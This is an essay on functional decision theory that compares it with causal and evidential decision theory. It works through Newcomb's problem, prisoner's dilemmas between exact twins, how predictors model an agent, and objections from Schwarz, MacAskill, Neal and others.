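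In the same notation, CDT maximises *E(V | do(ACT = a), OBS = x)*, where *ACT* is the agent's physical act and *OBS* is her observation. The two formulas handle observations differently, which matters once she has seen evidence of the prediction. Otherwise they differ in what the agent imagines changing. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) summarises FDT's advice as "Intervene on your algorithm, not on your action." Yudkowsky and Soares explain this difference using types and tokens. A word printed twice on a page is one type with two tokens. CDT varies a token, this particular act, while FDT varies the type.

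For Newcomb's problem, the graph has arrows from the FDT variable to both the agent's act and the prediction, and another from the prediction to the opaque box. Suppose that the predictor is right 99% of the time. Setting the variable to one-boxing makes the agent take one box and gives a 99% chance that it is full. Setting it to two-boxing makes her take both and gives a 1% chance that the opaque box is full. The expected payoffs are:

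*one-boxing: 0.99 × 1,000,000 = $990,000; two-boxing: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = $11,000.*

EDT gives the same figures here, but it can differ from FDT on medical cases like Nozick's. In Yudkowsky and Soares's example, smoking is harmless but is evidence of a lesion that causes cancer. The simplest form of EDT advises against smoking, while FDT recommends it because the lesion does not depend on the agent's decision procedure. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that more careful versions of EDT also recommend smoking, but those versions recommend two-boxing too.

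An accurate predictor is not enough for FDT to recommend one-boxing. Levinstein and Soares imagine that 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes and that the predictor looks only at eye colour. A blue-eyed agent who knows this and follows FDT will take both boxes, because her reasoning had no bearing on the prediction.

An agent who follows FDT against an ordinary predictor will be almost certain that the opaque box is full, but she still won't take the other box as well. In her calculation, taking both boxes means that her procedure returned two-boxing, which the predictor would probably have foreseen. Yudkowsky and Soares reject the dominance argument for two-boxing for the same reason, comparing it to imagining a working calculator that shows 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum remains 7336. They argue that each theory has its own version of dominance, depending on what it holds fixed, so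 dominance can't decide between the theories. This is a fair reply to two-boxers, but it doesn't give a reason to hold fixed what FDT holds fixed. For that, they rely mainly on the fact that agents who follow FDT tend to end up richer, which two-boxers have never accepted as the test.

### The prisoner's dilemma between exact twins

The case that Carlsmith finds most convincing against CDT has no predictor. An artificial intelligence runs on deterministic software, and someone makes a perfect copy of it. The two are far apart and receive identical inputs. Each can either send the other a million dollars (cooperate) or take a thousand for itself (defect), and each cares only about its own money. The payoffs to one of them, which are also those of Yudkowsky and Soares's version, are:

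| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Defect | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

This table is the same as the one for Newcomb's problem, with the twin's choice in place of the forecast. CDT recommends defecting, because defecting pays $1,000 more whatever the twin does. Under FDT, the agent sets the output of the procedure that both twins run, which rules out the two cells in which they choose differently. She therefore gets $1,000,000 if she cooperates and $1,000 if she defects.

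The result doesn't require a perfect copy. If errors in running the shared procedure make the twins less likely to act alike, the calculation is the same as for a fallible predictor, and cooperation is better whenever the probability that they act alike exceeds 0.5005.

Carlsmith illustrates the connection by giving each twin a whiteboard. Even if someone offered them ten million dollars to write different things, they would fail, because any trick that occurred to one would occur to the other. He concludes that it makes no sense to consider what would happen if one defected while the other cooperated. Nobody is rewarding either twin for its character, so two-boxers can't use their common reply that Newcomb's predictor simply rewards irrational people. They can still say that each twin would have been $1,000 better off defecting, given what the other actually did. The dispute is then about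 whether a comparison with an outcome that could not have occurred should guide a choice.

Levinstein and Soares test this with a case from the philosopher Arif Ahmed. Death tells a man in Damascus, "I am coming for you tomorrow." Death has already chosen Damascus or Aleppo by perfectly predicting where the man will go. The man values his life at $1,000 and can travel to Aleppo for free. He can also pay $1 to choose the city by flipping a truly random coin, whose result Death cannot predict.

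Under FDT, staying and fleeing are both worth nothing, because Death's choice of city matches the man's either way. The coin gives him an even chance of survival and is worth $499, so he should buy it. The standard versions of CDT hold Death's location fixed while the man considers each city. If he thinks there is a chance *q* that Death is in Damascus, fleeing seems to be worth $1,000 × *q* and staying $1,000 × (1 − *q*). One of these is always at least $500, so he refuses the coin, even though he knows he will die without it. This is harder for a causal decision theorist to accept than two-boxing, because the man can't complain that Death offers better prospects to other kinds of people.

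### Why the agent need not doubt where she is

The twins also show how FDT differs from the argument that the agent may be a simulation. Suppose a twin doesn't know which computer she is running on. On either one, defecting causes her to gain $1,000, and cooperating causes only the other twin to gain. A selfish causal reasoner therefore defects, whatever probability she assigns to being on each computer. Uncertainty about location helped in Newcomb's problem because the simulation and the original both wanted the original to have the money.

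Carlsmith adds a version in which one twin wears a blue hat and the other a red one, so each knows which it is. He still thinks they should cooperate if the hats make little difference to how they decide. Uncertainty about which twin one is can't be the reason to cooperate here, but FDT requires only that the twins' decisions come from the same procedure.

When both approaches recommend one-boxing, they calculate its advantage differently. An agent who is unsure which instance she is can influence either the act or the prediction, but not both, and with evenly split credence the advantage of one-boxing was $499,500. Under FDT, a single output determines both, so the agent compares $1,000,000 with $1,000 and finds an advantage of $999,000. This is twice the earlier figure because she gives each effect full weight instead of half, which she can do even if she is certain that she is the original.

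She also does not need to ask whether the simulation is conscious, or whether there is one at all. Levinstein and Soares suggest that Death might just look the man up in a reliable appointment book. They hold that the entry still depends on what the man's procedure returns, even though Death never runs that procedure. This leaves open what makes a book or a model reliable in the right way, but the agent does not have to imagine being inside either one.

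FDT also avoids the bad outcome in Neal's case of three simulations, where two-boxing by every instance was stable for a causal reasoner. An agent following FDT compares a world in which all the instances take one box with a world in which they all take both, rather than treating the other instances' choices as given, and so she takes one box. This works only for instances that share her decision procedure. She still has to form an ordinary expectation about anyone who uses a different one.

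### Whether the person or the procedure is in control

Carlsmith describes the twin's power over the distant whiteboard as a strange kind of control. If she writes a message to her copy, she finds the same message on her own board, apparently from her copy. Each can regard the other as a puppet, though both are acting freely. Soares thinks this seems strange only because Carlsmith uses "you" to refer to one of the two bodies. On his view, the word refers to both exact copies, so the person writes on both boards.

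A whole person could therefore control the past in a limited sense. If exact copies of her exist at different times, she controls the effects of each one, and some of those effects may come before the later copies. She can't control anything earlier than her first instance. The later copy also can't have seen what the earlier one brought about, because their experiences would then differ and they would no longer be exact copies.

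Soares doesn't think ordinary prediction works like this, because a predictor such as Omicron needs to model only his decision procedure. He credits that procedure, not himself as a whole person, with controlling the earlier prediction, and he explains why with an example of two people using calculators. One checks whether 7 divides 1331 and bets on the answer. Later, the other checks whether 1331 is prime, which includes dividing by 7. It would be odd to say that the second, longer calculation was responsible for the bet. Soares regards himself as a longer calculation that contains his decision procedure.

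Carlsmith asked whether Soares controls the output of his own algorithm. Soares replied that the algorithm controls his output, since he can't make it return two-boxing. He also doesn't think a person can overrule her own decision procedure. If she seems to have done so, he thinks she has misidentified the part of her that decides.

Carlsmith still felt that he would control the distant squid-like creature that shared only his algorithm. But his essay gives Soares some support, because he writes that the sense of control is strongest when he can act for any reason, however whimsical, and the other being will still do the same. The squid would not meet this condition, since it would match his decision about the boxes but not a drawing he made on impulse.

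Their exchange about the stag hunt helps separate the facts from the choice of words. Soares asked whether Carlsmith, playing against him from across a room, would feel that he controlled Soares's move. Carlsmith could imagine feeling that way, because if he hunted hare, a good enough predictor of him would probably hunt hare too. Soares agreed that a person controls a predictor who looks at her and copies her answer, but two players who each do the same short calculation are not copying each other.

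It matters what would make the other player's move change. Both players would hunt hare if the shared calculation favoured it, but if Carlsmith went after the stag on a whim, Soares would not follow. A player who believed he controlled the other man's move, whatever his own reasons, could end up hunting a stag alone. Soares worries about this kind of mistake when he says it is misleading to talk of "you" controlling the other player.

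Once Carlsmith and Soares agree about which changes would carry over, they have little left to dispute except how to describe them. Carlsmith expected the discussion to become a debate about the best way to talk. He found Soares's usage coherent and had no strong preference for his own. Soares thought his own usage was the better way to interpret the word "you", but he treated that as a separate question from whether the concept makes sense.

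Carlsmith's position also shows that an agent can identify with her whole self and still take one box. To get from "I am the whole person" to "I should take both boxes against Omicron", she must also assume that only what the whole person controls should count. Carlsmith does not assume this, because he is willing to consider anything that varies with his choice. Yudkowsky similarly sets aside whether a copied mind is "really you", since his theory requires only that one computation has several physical instances. Under FDT, the right choice depends on what the agent varies when she imagines choosing differently, whatever she takes "you" to mean.

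### Whether anyone can choose what a function returns

A causal decision theorist can object that a decision procedure, in the sense FDT requires, is an abstract object. Its output for a given input is a mathematical fact, like the sum of 6288 and 1048, so it has no location and nobody can alter it. On this view, a person can move her hand towards one box or two, but she can't follow advice to set the output of a function.

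Schwarz raises a closely related difficulty in *On Functional Decision Theory*, which draws on his referee report on Yudkowsky and Soares's paper. An agent who follows FDT has to suppose that a function returns a different act from the one it in fact returns, which is mathematically impossible. In an ordinary proof, anything follows from an impossible supposition, so supposing that FDT recommends two-boxing would imply both that the opaque box is empty and that it holds a million dollars. Schwarz also asks what should stay fixed under the supposition. If the procedure had given a different answer to this problem, it might have given different answers to other problems too. FDT could then recommend an act in this problem because of the benefits of a different act in another.

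Part of the reply is that FDT doesn't require abstract objects to affect the physical world. Yudkowsky says his extra node represents uncertainty about what follows from the agent's existing beliefs, and that he isn't claiming that computations exist independently. Yudkowsky and Soares also take no position on whether logical objects exist. They say they could instead have described interdependent decision-makers as depending on each other.

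The theory's defenders also deny that choosing an output requires changing anything. Levinstein and Soares argue that an agent who is free to cooperate or defect controls her algorithm, and therefore her twin's, because they are the same algorithm. On this account, her deliberation is one run of that algorithm, and she determines its output by finishing the run.

Carlsmith's account of determinism supports this reply. Suppose someone copies a deterministic program on Monday, and the program makes a choice on Friday. Its code and its state on Monday already settle what it will choose. If this means the program cannot choose its output, then it cannot choose its physical act either, because the act is just as settled. Carlsmith distinguishes changing a fact from deciding what will always have been true, and thinks the second is enough for choice. So a causal decision theorist who believes people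 can choose in a deterministic world cannot reject the reply just because the output is already settled.

She can still distinguish acts from functions. If someone jolts one calculator so that it shows the wrong number, the other still gives the right answer. Interfering with one instance has effects that spread from that place, and CDT traces those effects, but no such interference changes the function itself. Defenders of FDT can accept this, because they do not think deliberating is like being jolted. They regard a decision as the procedure working properly, and when it does, its instances give the same output.

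Yudkowsky and Soares have a less complete answer to the problem of impossible suppositions. Yudkowsky points out that any deterministic agent has to consider outputs that she will not return. Until she decides, she does not know which these are, so she is not supposing anything she knows to be impossible. Yudkowsky and Soares add that mathematicians reason about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, even though its falsity may be impossible. But Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no satisfactory general account of such reasoning, and call this FDT's main drawback compared with CDT.

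Schwarz asks why the agent should not instead suppose something possible, such as that she is the kind of agent who takes one box. Yudkowsky and Soares had considered a similar alternative, in which she imagines using a different function. They rejected it because the predictor modelled the function she actually uses. For the forecast to match her choice, she would have to imagine the predictor forecasting as if her actual function behaved differently, which requires the impossible supposition that the alternative was meant to avoid.

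Schwarz also thinks that FDT takes too much into account. He describes a man who is certain that having children would make him miserable, and who has reason to believe that his father faced exactly the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. FDT therefore tells him to have children. Having them can't cause his father to have had him, and it makes his own life much worse. An advocate of FDT could accept this result because the man owes his life to the procedure that produces it. A person who thinks of himself as one individual with one choice to make will find it hard to see why he should make himself miserable now.

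Yudkowsky and Soares's formula cannot settle the disagreement, because it takes the graph of dependence as an input. They say that how to construct this graph is perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. A two-boxer could use the same formula, leave out the arrow from her procedure to the prediction, and conclude that she should take both boxes. To show that she is wrong, a defender of FDT has to explain what makes a prediction depend on her procedure.

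## What a predictor's model must share with the agent

How a predictor makes its forecast determines whether the forecast depends on the agent's decision procedure. The predictor might simulate the whole person, work out only what her decision procedure returns, or look up how similar people have chosen in the past. With the standard prizes, EDT recommends taking one box if the predictor's success rate is above 50.05%, which any of these methods could achieve. But the methods copy very different amounts of the agent, so the advice depends on what "you" refers to. The table assumes that the agent counts only what "you" can bring about.

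| What the predictor does | "You" as one physical instance | "You" as every instance of the full mental state | "You" as every instance of the decision procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulates the whole person | One box, if she may be the simulation and cares about the original | One box | One box |
| Works out only what the procedure returns | Both boxes | Both boxes | One box |
| Uses traits or statistics | Both boxes | Both boxes | Usually both boxes |

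### A model of the whole person

The most thorough predictor copies everything that could affect the choice. Neal quotes the philosopher David Lewis, who in 1979 proposed making a replica of himself, putting it in a replica of his situation and seeing whether it takes the thousand dollars. The situation matters because a pencil lead that breaks mid-calculation might change the decision, so the predictor has to model the room, and someone has to isolate it from the outside world.

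Neal thinks that to reach an accuracy of, say, 99.99%, a predictor would have to understand how brains work and run a model of the agent forward. The agent's choice might depend on details as fine as the strengths of the connections between brain cells. No earlier participant will have had the same connection strengths, so records of past choices cannot show which choice they lead to.

An artificial intelligence on an ordinary digital computer would be much easier to predict than a human, because the predictor could copy its state exactly and run the copy on a faster machine in the same artificial surroundings. Neal accepts that this would give a perfect forecast, but he treats it as a different problem because Newcomb's problem is about human choices.

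An exact copy of a program shares its full state, but a simulated human probably would not share the original's, if Neal is right that some people's simulations would sometimes decide differently from them. Strictly, then, if "you" refers to every instance of the full mental state, it excludes the simulation. The agent may still be unable to tell which of two nearly identical minds is hers, but then she one-boxes for the same reason as a single instance who is unsure where she is. If "you" refers to the decision procedure, small errors elsewhere in the simulation do not matter, provided they do not change the steps of the decision.

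### A model of the decision procedure alone

Soares's Omicron can predict whether a person would one-box, even though it cannot predict what she would draw. Its model needs to contain only the problem, what she wants and the rule she uses to compare her options. The prediction can be as reliable as she is at following that rule.

This conflicts with Aaronson's claim that the task is "you-complete". His predictor must model everything the choice *might* depend on, whereas Omicron models only what the choice *does* depend on. An engineer doesn't need to model the paint on a calculator's case to be sure that its colour won't affect a sum. Similarly, Omicron needs some reason to think that a childhood memory won't interfere with the agent's decision, but it can have that reason without knowing the memory.

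Neal makes a point that supports Omicron here. He notes that perfectly rational participants would all make the same choice, so predicting them would be trivial, and he excludes them for that reason. A predictor would have to model much more of the people Soares describes as still wavering over Newcomb's problem.

Suppose that 90 of 100 participants decide by a short calculation that Omicron can reproduce, and the other ten decide on a whim. If Omicron is right about all of the 90 and half of the ten, its overall accuracy is 95%. A participant who knows she is one of the 90 should expect it to be right about her. One who knows she will decide by counting the letters in old friends' names should treat the prediction as no better than a coin toss, and take both boxes. Aaronson's claim is therefore plausible for a predictor that must be reliable about every possible person, including those determined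 to be unpredictable, but a predictor that only needs to be right about someone with settled views can use a much less detailed model.

### Forecasts from traits and statistics

A predictor may not need to model anyone's reasoning. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, William MacAskill (2019) suggests that Scots might tend to take one box and the English to take both, so a predictor could beat chance just by asking about nationality. Or the predictor might paint the transparent box the agent's favourite colour and expect her to struggle to leave it behind.

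Neal describes how someone could build such a predictor with present-day technology. The predictor sorts people into groups and estimates what fraction of each group would take one box. In one of his examples, 80% of the population belong to a group in which 5% would one-box, and the other 20% belong to a group in which 55% would. A predictor that went by the majority in each group would correctly predict 73.3% of one-boxers and 89.4% of two-boxers. If it instead predicted one-boxing for everyone in the smaller group and for a random 13.9% of the larger one, it would be right 77.0% of the time for both one-boxers and two-boxers.

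Narrower groups allow better forecasts but require more data. Twenty yes-or-no attributes produce more than a million combinations, too many to sample each one. If the predictor assumes that the attributes and the choice affect each other only in pairs, it has only 231 quantities to estimate. It also needs to observe real choices, because people's answers to hypothetical questions are a poor guide. Neal's predictor therefore runs sham games first. It convinces people that it already has a certain accuracy, watches what they do, and checks whether the results would support that accuracy. If not, it tries again with a lower figure. Neal admits that this would require a lot of money and loose ethical standards.

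A small experiment from 1992 makes the idea more credible. The psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky told 40 people that a computer program had used their earlier answers to questions about the Prisoner's Dilemma to predict their choice in a Newcomb problem. No such program existed, and the stakes were only about a dollar, but 65% took one box. A simple rule applied to the earlier answers would have correctly predicted the choices of 70% of the one-boxers and 71% of the two-boxers. Neal warns that these figures are probably too high, because the experimenters chose the rule using the same 40 people.

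The predictor's accuracy must also apply to this particular agent. It doesn't if she can deduce the forecast from her group, as the philosophy student in the game show could. Neal shows that the problem still arises if she doesn't know her group, which is plausible when the groups depend on brain volume or gene variants. It also arises if she knows her group but has no information that distinguishes it from the others. Knowing the groups' sizes can change the accuracy she should expect. In one of his calculations, with an overall accuracy of 70%, a member of a group containing 80% of the population should expect a 71.7% chance that the predictor is right about her, while a member of the remaining 20% should expect 63.1%.

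Private knowledge is a bigger problem. If the predictor knows only which group an agent belongs to, an agent who thinks of an unusual argument for two-boxing may doubt that the predictor has allowed for it. Neal answers that the predictor can keep its categories secret or make them so narrow that apparently unusual traits are common within them. He claims only that one can imagine such a scheme without fantastic technology, not that he has shown it would work in practice.

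### Neal's case for taking both boxes

Neal imagines a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, who differ in ancestry, religion, diet and reading. A predictor there is right 80% of the time, but the agent doesn't know whether it uses church membership lists, library records, restaurant orders or bowling scores. As she reaches for both boxes, she expects the opaque one to be empty. Neal argues that if she knew which causes linked her choice to the forecast, she would see that taking both boxes is still better, and that because this is true whatever the causes are, she should also take both when she doesn't know them.

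Neal prepares for this conclusion with a version of the smoking lesion. Everyone enjoys smoking and knows that it is harmless, but the lesion that causes cancer also makes people adopt a decision rule that favours smoking. An advocate of EDT usually says that a smoker's craving is already evidence of the lesion, so smoking gives her no further evidence of it. That reply fails here because everyone has the craving. He thinks it is still rational to smoke.

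In another of his cases, the predictor makes the same forecast for everybody, according to what most of the population would do. The agent knows only that one-boxers make up either 80% or 20% of the population. If she thinks these equally likely and considers herself typical, choosing one box should make her

*(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 80%*

confident that one-boxers are the majority and that the opaque box is full. EDT therefore recommends one box. But the box is full for everyone or for no one, so the people who take both always leave with $1,000 more. One-boxers cannot point to their greater wealth, as they can in the standard problem.

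The philosopher Arif Ahmed disputes the step from what an agent should do when she knows the causes to what she should do when she doesn't. He holds that learning the causes gives her a different problem, because her act is no longer evidence about the box. Neal objects that, on this view, a follower of EDT in the lesion case would pay to be tested for the lesion and then smoke whatever the result, when she could have smoked without paying. Ahmed's position is consistent, but it implies that a test can be worth paying for even though it cannot change which act she chooses afterwards.

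FDT usually agrees with Neal about these predictors, since a forecast from nationality or bowling scores usually does not depend on what the agent's procedure returns. It can depend on it when enough of the people in the statistics use the same procedure. Suppose a predictor forecasts whatever the majority chose in a sample of 1,000 people. If 200 of them use the agent's procedure and the other 800 divide evenly, the sample contains 600 one-boxers when the procedure returns one-boxing and 400 when it returns two-boxing. An agent who identifies with her procedure should then take one box. If only two of the thousand used it, they would rarely change the majority. So FDT's advice depends on how the predictor obtained its statistics as well as on the trait it looks at.

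MacAskill objects that FDT recommends two-boxing against most of the predictors one could realistically build. Abram Demski, a decision theory researcher, suggested to him that FDT's defenders could accept this. MacAskill replied that the theory would then lose much of its motivation, because the intuition for one-boxing did not seem to depend on whether the predictor ran a simulation. Neal's examples give some reason to doubt that, because when one looks longer at an ordinary statistical method, the correlation seems less mysterious and two-boxing is easier to accept.

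### When the advice changes from two boxes to one

MacAskill also objects that FDT relies on a sharp distinction where none exists. In his example, a physical condition S, like the lesion, inclines people to one-box and also causes money to be in the opaque box. FDT treats this as a mere correlation and recommends taking both boxes. But if S has this effect because someone looks at S, sees that it will make the agent one-box, and puts the money in, MacAskill presumes that FDT recommends taking one box. He asks why it should matter that the influence passes through another agent. In intermediate cases, the onlooker may only partly understand what he is doing, or S may become more complicated by small steps until it resembles a predictor. At some point in the series, a tiny physical change would reverse FDT's advice.

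A defender of FDT can reject the assumption about the onlooker. Levinstein and Soares's predictor who looks only at eye colour is an agent too, yet they recommend two-boxing against it. On their view, the right choice depends on whether the output of the agent's procedure helps to determine the forecast, not on the onlooker's intelligence. If S is a gene that determines which rule people reason by, an onlooker who finds the gene must still learn what that rule recommends, either by working through it or by checking what its other users did. If S is merely correlated with one-boxing, as eye colour might be, he doesn't need to learn what the rule recommends.

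This changes where the line falls but doesn't remove it. Demski therefore argued that every decision theory has such jumps. If one act has an expected value of 0.999 and another has 1, a very small change can reverse which is better. CDT's advice can also switch when someone slightly adjusts a coin that determines which of two causal arrangements holds.

These comparisons are only partly reassuring. When expected values cross, the two acts are worth almost the same, so little depends on which side of the line the agent is on. In MacAskill's series, one-boxing seems to go from costing $1,000 to gaining almost a million in a single step. FDT avoids this if the agent can be unsure whether the forecast depends on her procedure. Let *d* be her credence that the forecast matches whatever her procedure returns, and suppose that otherwise it is independent of her procedure. One-boxing is then better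 by

*d × 1,000,000 − 1,000,*

which passes zero at *d* = 1/1,000. As S comes to resemble a predictor, *d* can rise gradually, and the advice changes where the two acts are equally good.

In *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) makes a related complaint that FDT can give different advice for two forecasting methods whose results always agree. Neal, who follows CDT, also treats an accurate simulation differently from an accurate statistic, so this is not unique to FDT.

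A harder question is what *d* measures. An agent who knows every physical detail of S can be unsure only about whether S runs her procedure, and MacAskill denies that there is any fact about this.

### Which procedure a physical process runs

MacAskill illustrates the point with two calculators. One is ordinary, and the other, from a foreign country, is identical except that it shows a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one doesn't. For 2 + 3, the foreign calculator shows −5. If the minus sign has its usual meaning there, this calculator adds the numbers and returns the negative of the answer, so it runs a different algorithm. If people in that country use the sign to mark positive numbers, both calculators run the same algorithm in different notations. MacAskill thinks nothing about the machines themselves determines which description is correct. He says the same of a predictor's simulation.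 FDT recommends taking one box if the simulation's symbols are interpreted so that it runs the agent's algorithm, and both boxes if they are interpreted so that it doesn't.

The philosopher Hilary Putnam raised this worry before FDT existed. In *Representation and Reality* (1988), he argued that every ordinary physical object implements every finite automaton without inputs. A finite automaton is an abstract machine that moves between a limited number of states by fixed rules. A rock passes through a series of physical states as its atoms move, and someone could label those states A, B, A and so on to match the states of any chosen automaton. If matching labels were enough, the rock would implement every such automaton.

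David Chalmers replied in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996) that the labels must also fit what the object would have done in other circumstances. A calculator that shows 5 for 2 + 3 would have shown 6 if someone had entered 2 + 4, but the labels on the rock don't support any such claim. Chalmers also required separate parts of the computation's state to correspond to separate parts of the object. On his account, an object can implement several computations, but not every computation.

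Chalmers's conditions help with one of MacAskill's examples, in which some process in the US economy might happen to have the same structure as FDT's algorithm. Supposing that the algorithm gave a different output would then mean supposing that the economy was different, though the economy has nothing to do with the boxes. The conditions make such a coincidence very unlikely, because the economy would have to respond as the algorithm does to every problem the algorithm could receive. But they do not distinguish between the two calculators, since both satisfy them on either reading of the minus sign.

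FDT may not need to settle whether a predictor's machine runs the agent's algorithm or its negative. Suppose the machine prints "two" whenever the agent's procedure returns one-boxing, and "one" whenever it returns two-boxing. If the predictor understands this notation, the opaque box will be full when the procedure returns one-boxing, so the agent should take one box. If the predictor misreads it, the box will be full when the procedure returns two-boxing, so she should take both. FDT's advice therefore depends on how the predictor uses the printout. This answer drops the requirement that the two systems run the same algorithm. A function and its negative are different functions, but anyone who knows the output of one can work out the output of the other.

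### Same outputs and same steps

Two systems can also return the same outputs by different steps. One calculator might add column by column while another counts upwards one at a time. Yudkowsky and Soares's definition of subjunctive dependence requires only that both compute the same function, and mathematicians identify a function by its outputs for all inputs.

Agreement on a single problem is clearly too weak a requirement. A man who always leaves money behind on principle will one-box, just as an FDT agent will, but he would one-box even if FDT recommended the opposite. Requiring the same steps is too strict, because Omicron might reach the agent's answer by a shorter route, and Death's appointment book goes through no steps. Even agreement on every problem may not be enough, because, as Bentham's Bulldog points out, FDT is supposed to distinguish a shared algorithm from a mere correlation.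 If a list of answers matched the agent's on every possible problem by luck, the match would seem to be a coincidence, like two calculators that both happen to be pink, so FDT needs some account of why the outputs match.

One reader of Bentham's Bulldog's essay proposed that two systems match if learning the output of one helps a reasoner work out the output of the other. The foreign calculator passes this test. The test is useful in the cases where FDT needs it, because an agent who is still deciding does not know what her own procedure will return. It seems pointless only for easy sums, which anyone can do directly.

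The reader applied it to twins in a Prisoner's Dilemma who are not quite identical. One is in a red room and the other in a blue one, and their programs are written in two languages that differ only in swapping capital and small letters. The first twin supposes that her program cooperates in the red room. If she swaps "red" and "blue" throughout the record of that computation, the record remains valid, so her program would also cooperate in the blue room. Translating the program into the other language doesn't change what it does. She can therefore conclude that her twin cooperates too, even though their programs' text and their observations differ.

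The test as it stands includes too much, because learning that one Scot took one box also helps someone guess what other Scots will do. Yudkowsky's comparison between calculators and dice suggests correcting this by assuming that the reasoner already knows all the relevant physical facts. Such a reasoner knows which traits the predictor looked at, so learning the agent's choice adds nothing. But the same reasoner could know every circuit of a simulation and still not know its output. A reasoner with unlimited mathematical ability would know the output too and would find no dependence anywhere, so the corrected test works only for a reasoner with limited mathematical ability.

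Demski is willing to accept that dependence is relative to what the agent is unsure of, and suggests treating it as subjective, as many people already treat probabilities. In one simplified theory he cites, what counts as possible for an agent depends on what it can prove, so a deterministic agent can still consider several acts. He concedes that subjective dependence adds to the indeterminacy already present in probabilities, and that more indeterminacy is worse.

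The drawback is that two equally sensible agents could receive different advice because one sees a proof that the other misses. The agents have little room to disagree when the predictor runs an exact copy of a program, since everyone accepts that the same program returns the same result from the same inputs, but they have much more when the predictor reasons in its own way about a human being.

Demski also replies to MacAskill that other theories need an account of what a system computes too. If minds are computations, who is suffering depends on what systems compute. Neal's causal argument for one-boxing when the predictor simulates the agent also depends on this, because it assumes functionalism. If nothing determines which algorithm the predictor's computer runs, then whether it produces the agent's thoughts is also undetermined, and she has no definite reason to wonder whether she is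 in the simulation. MacAskill's objection is therefore just as serious for an agent who identifies with a single instance but uses Neal's argument.

### Procedures that are only similar

A human predictor will rarely run another person's exact procedure. Bentham's Bulldog asks what FDT recommends when the predictor is a brother or a nearly exact copy. The agent has to suppose that her own function returns a different answer, and then ask what somebody else's function would return in that case. Bentham's Bulldog thinks this question has no answer, so FDT gives no advice about any predictor except an exact simulation. MacAskill has a similar difficulty with the nearest world in which a true sum is false. Because the laws of physics rely on mathematics, he imagines a world without atoms, which doesn't help the agent decide which boxes to take.

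Bentham's Bulldog argues that solving this problem by asking what the agent would expect if she *learned* that her procedure returned one-boxing would turn FDT into a form of EDT. If a gene inclines people to two-box and the predictor looks only for the gene, learning that her procedure one-boxes would make her think she lacks the gene, so she would one-box even though the predictor never considered her reasoning. Restricting the question to what other *algorithms* return does not help, because an algorithm might check for a lesion and then both damage a person's health and make her more likely to smoke. He concludes that FDT needs a measure of similarity between algorithms that ignores both irrelevant traits and the correlation between their results, and he doubts that one exists.

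Soares's stag hunt, in which two very different players share one short calculation, suggests a partial answer. Suppose the agent believes that her brother will follow the shared calculation with probability *s* and will otherwise act on an unrelated mood. In the twins' dilemma with Newcomb's payoffs, cooperating is better for her by *s* × 1,000,000 − 1,000, so she should cooperate if *s* is above 1/1,000. She doesn't need to say how a similar function would have behaved, because she has divided her brother's decision into a part identical to hers and a part independent of it. The method fails when two procedures resemble each other throughout but have no part exactly in common. It still requires her to suppose that the shared part returns an output that it does not in fact return.

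Bentham's Bulldog also describes a person who is psychologically identical to the agent until they face each other in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and who then defects. FDT seems to tell the agent to defect too. But then the two have the same algorithm, so she should cooperate, and if she cooperates, their algorithms differ, so she should defect. He specifies that she is not basing her choice on the other's, and asks what she has most reason to do given all the facts. The circle depends on holding the other person's act fixed while the agent's varies, which is impossible if both are working properly and have the same procedure and inputs. If chance makes them diverge, they shared a procedure until then, and the agent needs a probability that they will act alike. FDT can give advice based on that probability, but it cannot count them as sharing a procedure just because they ended up acting alike.

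### Supposing a different kind of agent

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz proposes that the agent suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A". This does not require supposing a mathematical falsehood, because some possible agents do choose A. He notes that these agents might not follow FDT but does not see why that should matter.

The change would remove a technical difficulty he raises. A reasoner who supposes that a function returns the wrong output presumably remains certain of basic arithmetic, which entails that the function does not return that output. Her revised credences then violate the ordinary laws of probability, because they give probability 1 to some claims but not to everything those claims entail. An agent who merely supposes that she is a different kind of agent can remain certain of arithmetic without violating those laws.

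How well the suggestion works depends on what else she revises. If she treats the kind of agent she is as evidence about what caused it, then being the kind who smokes suggests that she has the lesion, and she should abstain, as in the simplest form of EDT. She could instead hold the causes fixed and revise only the effects of being that kind of agent. Those effects include a whole-person simulation and Omicron's calculation, because both predictors based their forecasts on examining her. They don't include her nationality or her genes. On this reading, she takes one box against the first two predictors and both boxes against a predictor who uses traits, as FDT usually recommends. She doesn't need to decide which algorithm any machine runs.

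The same reading gives sensible advice in Schwarz's case of the man who would be miserable with children. His father's choice is not an effect of what kind of agent the son is, so the son has no reason to have children and be miserable in order to have been born. Yudkowsky and Soares object that the predictor modelled the function the agent actually uses. Their objection is weaker on this reading, because if the agent had been of a different kind, the predictor would have examined that kind instead.

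The suggestion supports cooperation in fewer cases than FDT does. If someone copied the agent after she became the kind of person who cooperates, her being that kind of person is a cause of her twin's choice, so she still has reason to cooperate. But Carlsmith's squid-like creature, ten light-years away, came to share her procedure independently. The creature would be the same if she were a different kind of agent, so she would defect against it in a Prisoner's Dilemma. FDT would have her cooperate because it treats the two choices as outputs of one procedure, regardless of how she and the creature came to share it.

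## When the agent has already seen evidence of the prediction

In the ordinary Newcomb problem, the agent chooses before learning anything about the forecast. In other problems, she first sees the forecast or something that depends on it. The predictor then has to decide what the agent it models has seen, as well as whose choice it is forecasting. Two exact copies may choose differently if one sees a full box and the other an empty one. If the predictor modelled only the copy that sees a full box, an agent who sees an empty one may not be the agent whose choice it forecast.

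### Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes

Gary Drescher devised a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. As Yudkowsky and Soares state it, the predictor puts $1,000,000 in the second box only if it forecasts that the agent would leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. If she does see both boxes full, CDT recommends taking both, because she then gets $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. EDT also recommends taking both, because once she has seen the million, her choice is no longer evidence about whether it is there. FDT recommends taking only the second box, though Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that the most common view is that she should take both.

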